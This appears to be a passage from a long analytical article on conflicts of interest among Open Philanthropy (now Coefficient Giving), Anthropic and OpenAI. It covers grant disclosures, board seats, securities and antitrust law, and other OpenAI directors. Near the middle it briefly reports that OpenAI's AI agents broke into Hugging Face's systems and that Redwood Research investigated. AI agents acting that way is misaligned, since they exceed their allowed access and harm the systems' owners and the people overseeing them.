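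California's SB 1047 is a clearer case. Open Philanthropy had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose campaigning arm was one of the bill's official sponsors. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic sought to narrow the bill. After legislators amended it, Dario Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. A group that Open Philanthropy had supported was therefore asking for more than Anthropic would accept, on a bill that would have imposed real costs on the company.

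A bias towards Anthropic could also show up in proposals that never got money, especially campaigns for a pause in AI development. Some campaigners have complained that funders linked to effective altruism avoid such work because they could lose influence inside the companies. Moskovitz told Stratechery that a pause was the aim of one group of effective altruists and that he had not signed the letter calling for one. A funder might also turn down these campaigns because it thought a pause was impractical or unwise, so a lack of funding doesn't by itself show that the funder was protecting shares.

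The only publicly known restriction on AI policy grants looks political rather than commercial. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog on the EA Forum, wrote that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, so his team recommended those projects to other donors. The couple's preferences therefore affected which policy groups got their money, but this does not suggest that they were trying to help Anthropic.

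### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 the argument moved from Open Philanthropy's grants to Anthropic's own lobbying. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry or company gets regulation to serve its own interests. According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups.

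Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* reported that Dario Amodei also rejected the charge and that Reid Hoffman, who had once sat on OpenAI's board with Karnofsky, defended Anthropic.

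Sacks made a similar complaint in 2026, that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". The DMV, which issues driving licences in many American states, is a byword for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is a good reply to the claim that rules would cripple AI, but it does not answer the charge of regulatory capture, because an industry can thrive under rules that mainly benefit its largest companies.

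Sacks's theory is difficult to test from Anthropic's actions. The company has given its own money to Public First Action, a political group, arguing that the country needs good AI policy soon. A company would make such a donation if it expected to profit from regulation or if it was frightened of its own technology. Anthropic's efforts to weaken SB 1047 fit the theory badly, since a company seeking protection from start-ups might be expected to want a bill aimed at the largest developers. But Anthropic may have judged that this bill would do more harm than good.

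Even if Sacks were right about Anthropic, that would not show that Open Philanthropy was part of the strategy. The funder was worried about AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and it paid for policy research at Georgetown from 2019, two years before Moskovitz invested in the company, so the shares cannot explain why it started funding this work. They could have made it less willing to change course later, though nobody has produced an example.

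### Donations from Anthropic's shareholders

The funder may soon have a larger interest in Anthropic's success than it ever had through Moskovitz's stake. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. It already seeks donors on its website who want to give more than $250,000 a year, according to Transformer. If one co-founder gave it a tenth of the $11.4 billion in the table above, the donation would be more than half of what it expected to give away in 2026.

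Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said that Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be true of its staff, since Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* bans them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. But a ban on staff trading does not address an organisation's hope of attracting donors whose wealth is in one company.

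TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points to the further problem that if AI shares fell sharply, the money for independent checks on AI companies would shrink too, possibly when those checks were most needed.

The nonprofit in that headline is Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then asked Redwood to help investigate. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in November 2025. This meant that a group that depended on a funder with close ties to Anthropic was examining a serious failure at Anthropic's main competitor. OpenAI had good reason to notice this but chose Redwood anyway, either because it trusted the researchers to be fair or because few other people could do the work.

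## What Open Philanthropy disclosed, and to whom

The people who approved Open Philanthropy's grants needed to know about its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic to guard against bias, the two companies' boards needed to know what might sway their directors, and the public needed to judge how far to trust the work Open Philanthropy funded. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy informed all three by describing the ties on the OpenAI grant page, but five months later it stopped publishing such descriptions for most grants.

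### The change of August 2017

Since August 2017, Open Philanthropy has generally disclosed personal ties only to the people who approve grants. It also removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, employees who investigate grants must report relationships that might be relevant, and decision-makers consider these before approving any grant or investment. Employees who are unsure whether a relationship matters should report it.

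Open Philanthropy said it made the change because its thinking about what was important to share publicly had evolved, and because some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees.

The privacy argument has merit because a disclosure describes at least two people, and one of them usually doesn't work for the funder. Somebody at a small charity who once dated a grantmaker may not want everyone who looks up the charity's funding to read about it. In an online forum discussion of the policy, one commenter asked another to delete a reference to a relationship for much the same reason.

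But Open Philanthropy could have disclosed conflicts publicly and still protected most people's privacy. It could have written that the investigator had a close personal tie to a senior employee of the grantee, and that a colleague without such a tie had reviewed the grant. Readers might guess the names if the grantee had only four employees, but usually they could not.

Open Philanthropy's other reason for disclosing a tie is weaker: it still publishes one when it thinks this would help others learn from its work and do more good with their own giving. That is a sensible test of what other donors would find useful, but it serves sceptical outsiders poorly, because a tie that embarrasses the funder may teach other donors nothing.

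Before the change in August 2017, a page with no disclosure was some evidence that the investigator had no close tie to the grantee, but afterwards it was almost no evidence of that.

Outsiders also lost a way to check for favouritism. Suppose a funder makes 200 grants, 40 of them to organisations where its staff have friends or relatives. Outsiders can check whether those 40 grants were unusually large, or whether the funder renewed them after poor results, only if it publishes the ties rather than just recording them internally.

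Critics on the forum worried that Open Philanthropy could now make a grant with ties like those behind the OpenAI grant without telling the public about them, and the policy does allow that. Open Philanthropy might still have chosen to publish the ties behind a $30 million grant, but that would have meant choosing to expose itself to criticism.

### Why the OpenAI disclosure stayed up

Open Philanthropy kept a few old disclosures, either because people had already discussed the ties publicly or because the ties were important to understanding the basic case for a grant. It did not say which reason applied to OpenAI. The second reason fits well, since the grant page had listed informal relationships between the two organizations' staff as a reason to expect the partnership to work.

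Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for leaving up the disclosure most likely to attract criticism, but the disclosure went out of date. In 2020 it still described Karnofsky as engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher. By then he had married her, she was running OpenAI's safety and policy work, and her brother was its vice-president of research. One critic on the forum was not aware that Open Philanthropy had ever publicly reported the siblings' promotions.

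### How the current procedure works

Coefficient Giving publishes a summary of its internal conflict of interest policy. Under the policy, each grant investigator (the employee who looks into a possible grant and may recommend it) keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. The list includes family, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year.

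The legal team reviews the list and recommends how to handle each conflict, after consulting the organisation's leaders and, where appropriate, the investigator. It may have the investigator tell the other people who approve the grant about the conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or require the investigator to take no part in the investigation. When an investigation or renewal begins, the investigator must make sure their manager and any other approvers know about the conflict and the steps required.

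This is stricter than the approach Karnofsky defended in 2016, when he argued against requiring friends to recuse themselves. But recusal is still not automatic, even for a spouse. Critics have contrasted this with foundations that require employees to recuse themselves from any decision in which they have a conflict. A flexible rule has advantages, since someone who worked for a grantee ten years ago does not need the same treatment as someone married to its director.

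Coefficient's policy is flexible, and its choice of measure depends partly on whether it can find a reasonable alternative reviewer. AI safety is a small field with few such reviewers, so the policy may lead to the mildest measures even though strong ones are most needed there.

Employees also may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on important non-public information. These rules cover individual shares and bets on prediction markets but exempt ordinary index funds. The published summary does not name the restricted companies or mention shares that belong to a spouse. It also does not mention ownership, so employees could apparently keep shares they already held in a restricted company.

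It is also unclear whether the rules cover Tuna and Moskovitz. The policy applies to "team members", which may not include people who serve only on the organisation's boards.

### Seats on boards

Coefficient generally discourages employees from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees or potential grantees, because a director's duties of confidentiality and loyalty can conflict with an employee's responsibilities at Coefficient. It allows board membership under certain conditions, but suggests that employees consider becoming board observers or giving the organisation detailed feedback instead.

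The summary has no equivalent guidance on company boards. This is strange, because the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a company whose profits depend on the policies that grantees promote. Coefficient does say that employees should refuse gifts such as wine and chocolates from grantees if they politely can, and must disclose any they accept that are worth more than $50.

An older version of the summary, still on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025, came slightly closer to covering company boards. One of its examples of a lasting conflict was an employee who sits on the board of a company that sells services to Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board would fit that example only if Open Philanthropy was paying for Anthropic's services, and the example concerns purchasing, which was not the main problem with his seat. The older version had no section on nonprofit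 boards.

Another example was an employee whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Karnofsky was in this position after his wife joined OpenAI's management in 2018, during the three-year grant. Coefficient has since removed the examples. The earlier version also said that its lawyers prepared a list of "material conflicts" that required an investigator to take certain steps, whereas the current one says they recommend measures. This may only be a change of wording, because the current version still refers to required steps.

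Muehlhauser would still have had to report his Anthropic seat under either version. As an investigator of AI policy grants, he would have listed it among his other interests. Both versions also require employees to bring any remaining conflict to the legal team as soon as they can reasonably foresee it. He would also have needed approval for any director's fees. But neither summary includes a rule for the lawyers to use in deciding whether he could keep the seat. Both may be newer than his appointment, so he could have joined the board under different rules.

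These are summaries, and the full internal policy may cover company boards in detail. If it does, Coefficient could reassure outsiders by saying so in the summary.

### The 2017 grant under today's procedure

The table below shows how Open Philanthropy might have handled the OpenAI grant under the current policy. The middle column is informed guesswork, since no such procedure is known to have existed in March 2017.

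| Step today | Likely result for the OpenAI grant | What happened in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| List the ties | Karnofsky lists his fiancée, her brother and his housemate Christiano | Open Philanthropy published these ties |
| Legal review, consulting leaders | The lawyers consult Tuna or Moskovitz, because Karnofsky is the leader with the conflict | No known legal review of the ties |
| Choose a measure | An independent reviewer assesses the grant and Karnofsky stays out of the recommendation | No known independent reviewer or recusal |
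| Tell the approvers | Karnofsky tells Tuna and Moskovitz | They very probably knew already |
| Consider the board seat | The lawyers suggest that he become an observer | Karnofsky became a director |
| Decide what to publish | The ties stay internal by default | The ties appeared on the grant page |

The procedure assumes that the person with the conflict has a manager, so it would have been awkward to apply to Karnofsky. The lawyers would have had to assess the head of their own organisation. An employee who investigated the grant on Karnofsky's behalf might have had no personal ties to OpenAI, but would still have known that their boss wanted the deal.

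It is also unclear whether the policy, which covers the funder's own team, would have applied to the technical advisers Dario Amodei and Christiano.

The advice about nonprofit boards would have mattered most. OpenAI was a nonprofit about to become a grantee, so Karnofsky's seat was the kind that Coefficient now discourages. If he had been only an observer, he could still have argued for safety but not voted, and Open Philanthropy might have decided that this was not worth $30 million. Or it might have used the exception for board service "under certain conditions" and made the same deal.

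On balance, today's procedure would probably have produced a more careful decision, and the public would have known less about it.

An older policy may have covered Open Philanthropy in March 2017, when it was still part of GiveWell. According to an excerpt posted on the forum, the policy bars transactions in which staff or board members have material interests that conflict with the charity's. Whether a conflict is material depends partly on the size of the transaction, whether the interested person took part in the board's vote and whether there were competing bids. The OpenAI grant was very large and had no known competing bid. But the rule apparently covered deals with the charity itself, and the OpenAI money came from Good Ventures, so GiveWell could reasonably have thought the rule did not apply.

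### What the two boards knew

Brockman knew Karnofsky's household well, and OpenAI's other directors could read about Karnofsky's engagement on the grant page, so OpenAI's leaders did not need a formal disclosure to know about his family.

What Karnofsky told the board after that is not public. American charities must state on their annual tax return whether they require directors to disclose possible conflicts each year, but the answer does not reveal what any director disclosed. The most important gap in the public record is from late 2020, when his wife was preparing to leave OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's procedures would not have filled that gap, because they exist to protect its own decisions.

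Anthropic's board likewise knew where Muehlhauser worked. He would have had more trouble disclosing particular decisions where his two jobs conflicted. If his team was considering funding a campaign that would affect Anthropic, telling the other directors could have meant revealing a grantee's confidential plans to a company the grantee wanted regulated. He could have left the room without giving a reason, but the other directors might have guessed it from the timing.

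### What people chose to disclose

Karnofsky has been fairly open in public about his conflicts of interest. He has written that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2023 he also disclosed what share of her equity she had pledged to give away, and he discussed the conflict in his interview with Patel that January. He made these disclosures even though they gave critics an easy reason to dismiss his views on AI policy.

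He told readers that the household owned equity in both companies but not how much it was worth, and a reader would reasonably treat $100,000 differently from $10 billion. He said he mentioned the conflict in meetings when he thought the other person might not know about it, but someone who had heard about the marriage might not have known about the shares.

Muehlhauser seems to have written much less about his position. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Levine, told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but that did not explain how he kept his two jobs separate. He was already leaving the board when he reportedly acknowledged the conflict.

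Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake would have been worth billions of dollars by November 2026. Levine, speaking for the couple, said the transfer was meant to prevent them from profiting personally when the shares could be sold on the public market, but he declined to name the nonprofit.

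Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders cannot check who controls it or whether it pays for AI policy work. If it does, some policy groups could have a funder whose wealth depends on Anthropic without anyone outside knowing. The couple may have a good reason for keeping the name private, such as avoiding many requests for money. Moskovitz has also criticised the company. He told the newspaper that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which someone trying to raise its share price would not be expected to say.

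Anthropic hired Karnofsky without announcing it, and a spokesperson confirmed the hire to Mathews and Goldman a month later. Karnofsky had already disclosed the job on his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic was then a private company and had no duty under securities law to announce the hire.

### What securities law requires

Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public brought new disclosure requirements. Regulation S-K, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's main set of rules on what companies must disclose, requires a company to report transactions above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers and their immediate families. The company's employment of a relative can count as a transaction. The company must identify the person, explain the relationship and give the approximate amount involved.

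Karnofsky qualifies both as Daniela Amodei's husband and as Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, since the rule counts in-laws as immediate family. Both Amodeis are directors and executive officers. A registration statement must normally cover the last three full financial years and the current year to date, which includes all of Karnofsky's time at Anthropic. The threshold can be lower for small companies, but Anthropic did not register as one.

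Anthropic almost certainly paid Karnofsky more than $120,000, in which case the rule required it to disclose his employment. A separate rule requires a table of the shares that directors and executive officers own or control. Lichtenberg found Karnofsky's options and stock units in that table, counted in his wife's total, but such a table does not list an employee's salary or duties.

The filing was much more precise about his wife's finances than his own disclosures had been. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the pay tables cover only two of the co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, because Anthropic does not count the others as executive officers. Each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Anthropic also gave each of them about 1.4 million stock options and 2.4 million stock units in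 February 2026, and another 537,000 units in July. Gerut estimates that these grants would be worth about $505 million to each sibling if the company were valued at $2 trillion. The stock units pay out over several years, and only if the Amodeis stay at the company. The household therefore benefits financially if Daniela Amodei keeps her job and if the share price rises.

Securities law would have required much less disclosure about Muehlhauser's conflict. The rule on related persons covers money that passes between a company and its insiders or their families. An Open Philanthropy grant to a group campaigning for AI regulation is not normally a transaction with Anthropic, even if an Anthropic director recommended it. A company's filing could therefore list a director's other job without mentioning the grants that made it a conflict of interest.

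The rules are also unlikely to reveal the size of Daniela Amodei's OpenAI stake. The ownership table covers a company's directors, its executive officers and anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. She left OpenAI in 2020, so even if OpenAI went public, it would probably not have to list a former vice-president with a small holding.

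## Leaving a board, stepping back and recusal: how the conflicts were resolved

Karnofsky ended only one of his conflicts of interest when he left OpenAI's board in autumn 2021. He was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and his wife was president of Anthropic. He gave up his posts at Open Philanthropy one by one over the next few years, and in January 2025 he went to work for Anthropic.

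### Running AI grants while his wife ran Anthropic

Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive in mid-2021 and put him in charge of more than half of its staff and giving. Karnofsky kept the rest, including the AI grants, which were the most likely to affect his wife's company, so the promotion did not reduce his conflict of interest. It probably had little to do with Anthropic, because he, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how the organisation could eventually run without him.

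As with Muehlhauser, the conflict was serious for only some of those grants, mainly the ones to groups that wanted to test Anthropic's models, criticise the company or campaign for rules it would have to follow.

No public document records Karnofsky recusing himself from an AI grant, though he may have done so privately, since Open Philanthropy no longer published such details by default. He did help decide how much Open Philanthropy gave to longtermist causes, which aim to protect the long-term future and include AI safety. Moskovitz wrote in February 2023, well over a year after Karnofsky's wife had co-founded Anthropic, that he, Tuna, Berger and Karnofsky had "always made" this decision together. Setting a budget is much less sensitive than choosing between applicants, and a larger AI safety budget would not obviously have helped Anthropic.

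### The leave of absence in 2023

Moskovitz's remark was a comment on *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), in which Karnofsky announced that he would step away for about three months from 8 March, leaving Berger to run the organisation alone. Karnofsky gave two reasons. He thought transformative AI might arrive within the decade, though he did not put the chance above 50%, and he suspected he could help more by working on safety directly than by making grants. He had also always wanted to help build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely, and he did not cite his marriage as a reason for the leave.

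Karnofsky planned to start with safety standards, written commitments by AI companies not to build or release systems that tests showed were too dangerous. The Alignment Research Center, founded by his former housemate Paul Christiano, was already working on them. Karnofsky wanted to help make the standards strict enough to protect people and practical enough for the major companies to accept.

The leave took him out of the day-to-day running of grants, but Open Philanthropy still employed him. The leave also gave him a new conflict, because Anthropic was one of the companies the standards would cover. If he advised that a safeguard was too expensive to require, his household might benefit.

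A commenter asked how he would handle this, warning that companies could design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and so avoid government regulation. The commenter added that people with conflicts of interest mostly go wrong through bias and self-deception rather than deliberate calculation.

Karnofsky replied in March that he would discuss what the conflict meant for any formal role he might take. He might advise without formal powers, or decide that he could not work on standards at all. For the moment he was only exploring and giving non-binding advice. He also pointed out that AI companies' employees would supply much of the advice on standards. They had a more direct conflict than he did, and he did not think anyone could exclude them from the discussion.

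Karnofsky was right about the employees, since rules written without them might be unworkable. But an Anthropic employee is likely to have Anthropic's interests in mind. Karnofsky himself came to these conversations from the largest funder in the field, and people who hoped for its money might have been reluctant to tell him he was wrong, even while he was on leave.

Stepping back also meant giving up influence, and one commenter was surprised that Karnofsky expected to do more for AI safety outside the chief executive's job than in it. Moskovitz accepted that Karnofsky had had a lot of influence in that job, but thought Karnofsky's knowledge of the field was rare and that he could apply it more directly.

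On 27 July 2023, Karnofsky announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he would not return as co-chief executive after his leave. He stayed on the staff as Director of AI Strategy and worked only on AI. He had thought he might join or start another organisation, but decided that Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to work on AI safety for the time being.

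This change removed his authority over the whole organisation but left his conflict hard for outsiders to assess. An applicant for an AI grant could easily have assumed that the Director of AI Strategy had a say in the decision. The announcement did not explain whether he did, and did not mention his marriage. It is not public whether he had the discussion he had promised about formal roles, or with whom.

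### From grants to policy advice

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff on 29 April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Berger had run the funder since July 2023, according to his announcement, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), which supports Karnofsky's statement that he was no longer much involved in grants. Karnofsky said he left partly because of the confusion about his role. He also wanted to get away from the power that a funder's staff have over people who need money.

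At Carnegie he planned to study which AI capabilities could make a global catastrophe more likely, how to spot them early and what protections they would require. He said this continued work he had been doing for about a year. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he also wrote there about the principles behind voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The move ended his employment at the funder but not his seat on its board, and in his new job he was assessing a type of policy that his wife's company had adopted.

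A commenter on *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* wrote that if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy in his new job, his conflict of interest seemed more alarming than it had been at a grantmaker.

Karnofsky answered two weeks later that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away". His new role gave him no authority over grants or other large resources, so he could only use his own time and make arguments. People would have to judge those arguments on their merits and decide how much to discount them because of his marriage.

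The commenter was right that policy affects Anthropic's value more than most grants do, but Karnofsky was also right that advice is easier to check than a funding decision. If he published a bad argument for a lenient rule, critics could answer it, but they might never have learned of a decision to refuse a grant to a group that wanted a strict rule.

That defence is strongest for published work. A congressional aide who spoke to him privately might have had neither the technical knowledge to test his argument nor another expert to ask. The move reduced his power but brought his work closer to the decisions in which his household had the most at stake.

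### The job at Anthropic

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Mathews and Goldman report that his title was member of technical staff and that he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his wife.

The job removed one problem, because readers would now know to treat his views on Anthropic's safety policy as an employee's rather than an independent analyst's. It also made use of his nearly two years of work on this kind of framework, and Anthropic might well have wanted to hire him regardless of his marriage.

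But the job also created a new conflict inside Anthropic. Kaplan had to judge the work of the company president's husband, which is awkward even for a senior executive. At OpenAI the positions had been reversed, with Karnofsky supervising his wife's boss. It is not public whether Anthropic keeps its president out of decisions about her husband's pay and promotion.

Karnofsky's conflict of interest matters more than it would for an ordinary couple who share an employer, because he works on the policy meant to hold back a model when its safeguards are inadequate. A delay could reduce the value of the couple's shares. Other Anthropic employees with shares have the same kind of interest, though usually a much smaller one. Karnofsky's closeness to the Amodeis could also help safety, because he can probably raise a concern with the company's two most senior executives more easily than other employees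 can.

There is no known public account of how he weighed the conflict before accepting the job, although in 2023 he promised to discuss its implications for any formal role.

### When Karnofsky left the funder's board

An undated version of Open Philanthropy's *Who We Are* shows that Karnofsky once sat on both of the funder's boards. Each had five members, including Tuna, Moskovitz and Berger. When he moved to Carnegie, he wrote that he would stay on the board "at least for the time being". By May 2025 Open Philanthropy no longer listed him on either board, so he left between 29 April 2024 and May 2025, but nobody seems to have announced the date.

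The date matters because he joined Anthropic in January 2025, in the middle of that period. If he left the board before then, the two roles never overlapped. If he left later, he could have been both a director of the funder and an Anthropic employee for up to about four months. He would then have been overseeing an organisation that funded his employer's critics, the reverse of Muehlhauser's conflict.

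Even that would have been less serious than it sounds if the board dealt only with matters such as budgets and senior appointments. Recusal from AI questions would also have been practical, because Open Philanthropy spent much of its money on other subjects, such as global health and farm animal welfare. There is no record of whether he recused himself from AI questions.

### What American law forbids

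Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, has banned some shared directors since 1914. A person may not be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The aim is to stop competitors from coordinating plans or exchanging secrets through a shared director or officer. A court can find a violation without proof that anyone was harmed or that the person did anything beyond holding both posts.

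The ban applies only if both corporations do business across state lines and compete closely enough that an agreement between them to stop competing would be illegal. Each must also have capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold that rises most years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set it at $54,402,000 for 2026.

There are exceptions for companies that hardly compete. The ban does not apply if:

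- either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200 (the 2026 figure);
- either company's competitive sales are less than 2% of its total sales; or
- each company's competitive sales are less than 4% of its total sales.

For example, suppose a company with $500 million in sales earns $8 million from a chatbot that competes with OpenAI's. That is above the first limit but only 1.6% of the company's sales, so one of its directors could legally sit on OpenAI's board.

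If someone was eligible when they joined a board and the two companies became competitors later, they have a one-year grace period to give up one of the posts.

Section 8 appears to cover private companies as well as publicly traded ones. Its text doesn't limit it to public companies, and in December 2024 the Department of Justice announced that the Chinese company Tencent had removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, a private company, after the department examined the arrangement. Fortune wrote in 2023 that Section 8 covers only publicly traded companies, which would have excluded both OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, but this appears to be a mistake.

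### When an organisation counts as the director

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and Muehlhauser on Anthropic's, but neither sat on both. A court could find an interlocking directorate only by treating Open Philanthropy itself as a director of both companies, acting through its two employees, a theory lawyers call deputisation.

In January 2025, the Department of Justice and FTC filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They took no position on the facts, but argued that a company can break the law by choosing an agent, deputy or representative to sit on a competitor's board. Whether someone is a deputy depends on the facts of each case, and mainly on whether the organisation is really doing the director's job through that person.

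The agencies also argued that calling someone an observer does not always avoid the ban. Musk had complained about Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who was a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. In the agencies' view, a company cannot use an observer to attend meetings from which the law would otherwise bar it.

This reading had support from both parties. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, wrote in the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that he agreed with filing the statement, though he would have left out its argument about a separate law against unfair competition. Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined his concurrence.

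### Whether Open Philanthropy had an illegal interlock

Open Philanthropy almost certainly did not break Section 8 in 2021, even if a court had accepted the deputisation theory.

The theory fits Karnofsky fairly well, because he got his seat through a deal between OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and the funder publicly described his involvement as the main benefit of its grant. It fits Muehlhauser less well, because nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy had a right to choose an Anthropic director. If he served only as an individual, the funder was not acting through him, even though it employed him.

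The dates are another obstacle, because the two men were directors at the same time only if Muehlhauser joined Anthropic's board in the company's first months.

Even then, the law's exceptions would probably have protected them. Anthropic's first funding round probably made it large enough for the law to apply, but it had no commercial product in 2021 and therefore almost no competitive sales. Karnofsky could also have relied on the one-year grace period, since he joined OpenAI's board in 2017, before Anthropic existed, and left within a year of Anthropic's founding.

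An argument based on Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, would be more speculative because she no longer worked for Open Philanthropy when her term overlapped with Muehlhauser's that year. Open Philanthropy gave money to her employer, but that alone would not make her its deputy, just as a professor does not become the deputy of whoever funds their university. The sales exception might no longer have applied, since both companies were selling AI models by then.

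Moskovitz was an observer at Anthropic in October 2025, but nobody from Open Philanthropy was then on OpenAI's board, so his role did not link the two companies through Open Philanthropy.

Section 8 also does not cover conflicts that arise from marriage. Karnofsky could be a director of OpenAI while his wife was an officer of Anthropic, because they are two people and neither was sitting on a board as the other's deputy. The law therefore did not apply to the most serious conflict. It would have applied more naturally to two Open Philanthropy employees with no personal ties to either company.

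### The gap for nonprofits

It is uncertain whether Section 8 would have covered OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was a director of a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit partnership. The law refers to "corporations" and does not exempt charities by name, and a nonprofit can be a corporation that engages in commerce. But the law's size test counts "undivided profits", an odd measure for an organisation with no owners to receive them.

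Exempting the nonprofit would let a competitor's director see the plans of a large business just because a charity controls it, which would defeat the law's purpose. But Congress wrote the size test for ordinary companies, and judges may be reluctant to extend it to a nonprofit. The agencies noted in their filing that OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, but did not discuss whether this mattered.

The FTC may also be able to close the gap under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which lets it act against unfair methods of competition. The law firm Cadwalader notes that the commission's Section 5 policy covers interlocks that the literal wording of the Clayton Act misses. This was the part of the 2025 filing that Ferguson disliked, and he doubted that it necessarily described the law correctly.

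Musk's lawsuit did not settle any of these conflicts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his claim about interlocking directorates in March 2025, in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. Musk had complained about Templeton and about Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, but the two had left OpenAI's board before he made the claim.

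The agencies had argued that resigning does not by itself end a case, because the person might return or the companies might still hold each other's secrets. The judge ruled that this principle applies only to a lawsuit that was valid when it began. A plaintiff who sues after the resignation must first show a present or threatened injury, and Musk had not. Anyone who sued today over Karnofsky's or Muehlhauser's old seat would probably have trouble showing one too.

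Musk's remaining claims also failed at trial. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict did not address how OpenAI had handled its directors' conflicts.

### Hoffman and Zilis left, D'Angelo stayed

Three other OpenAI directors had ties to possible competitors, and their cases give some idea of what OpenAI's board considered normal.

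Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. His venture capital firm, Greylock, was investing in start-ups that paid to use OpenAI's technology, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. Malay Mail (2023) quotes him as saying that leaving would "proactively put to rest any downstream potential issues" for OpenAI and for companies he had backed through Greylock. According to Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board*, he said that the board had always monitored his involvement for conflicts and that OpenAI had avoided them until then.

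Hoffman's exit was less voluntary than it sounded. According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), Altman had asked him to go and was adamant about it. Altman had a sound reason, since Inflection competed directly with OpenAI. But a board is supposed to supervise the chief executive, so it is risky to let the chief executive decide which directors' conflicts require resignation. The other directors should decide that. It is not known whether Altman put similar pressure on Karnofsky in 2021.

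Shivon Zilis's case is closer to Karnofsky's because it involved family. She and Musk had agreed to keep his paternity of her twins confidential. Local News Matters (2026) reported from her testimony that she told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after a news outlet informed her that it was about to publish the story. The board then voted to let her stay. According to Newswav, Brockman told the court, "We trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control."

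Zilis testified that she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with Musk while she was a director. The board could not check this, but it did consider her position and vote on it. Nobody has shown that it did the same for Karnofsky.

Zilis resigned once Musk was building xAI, a competitor that she expected would recruit from OpenAI, as Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*. She acted faster than Karnofsky, who stayed for months after Anthropic began, but he did much better on disclosure because Open Philanthropy published his engagement early in his term. Zilis later joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

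Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. He ran the question-and-answer site Quora, which launched Poe, a service for using AI chatbots. Loeber called this a significant conflict and thought D'Angelo was spending all his time on Poe. Soon after Hoffman and Zilis left, D'Angelo was promoting Poe at a San Francisco conference, according to *OpenAI's board needs to say something* (2023).

Altman defended D'Angelo in November 2023. According to TechPlugged's *Microsoft joins the OpenAI board as Sam Altman returns as CEO*, Altman said that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that it had seemed a good idea to have a customer on the board. He added that D'Angelo had been clear about possible conflicts and had offered to leave if necessary. OpenAI's board announced a new conflict of interest policy in March 2024, and D'Angelo stayed on the board.

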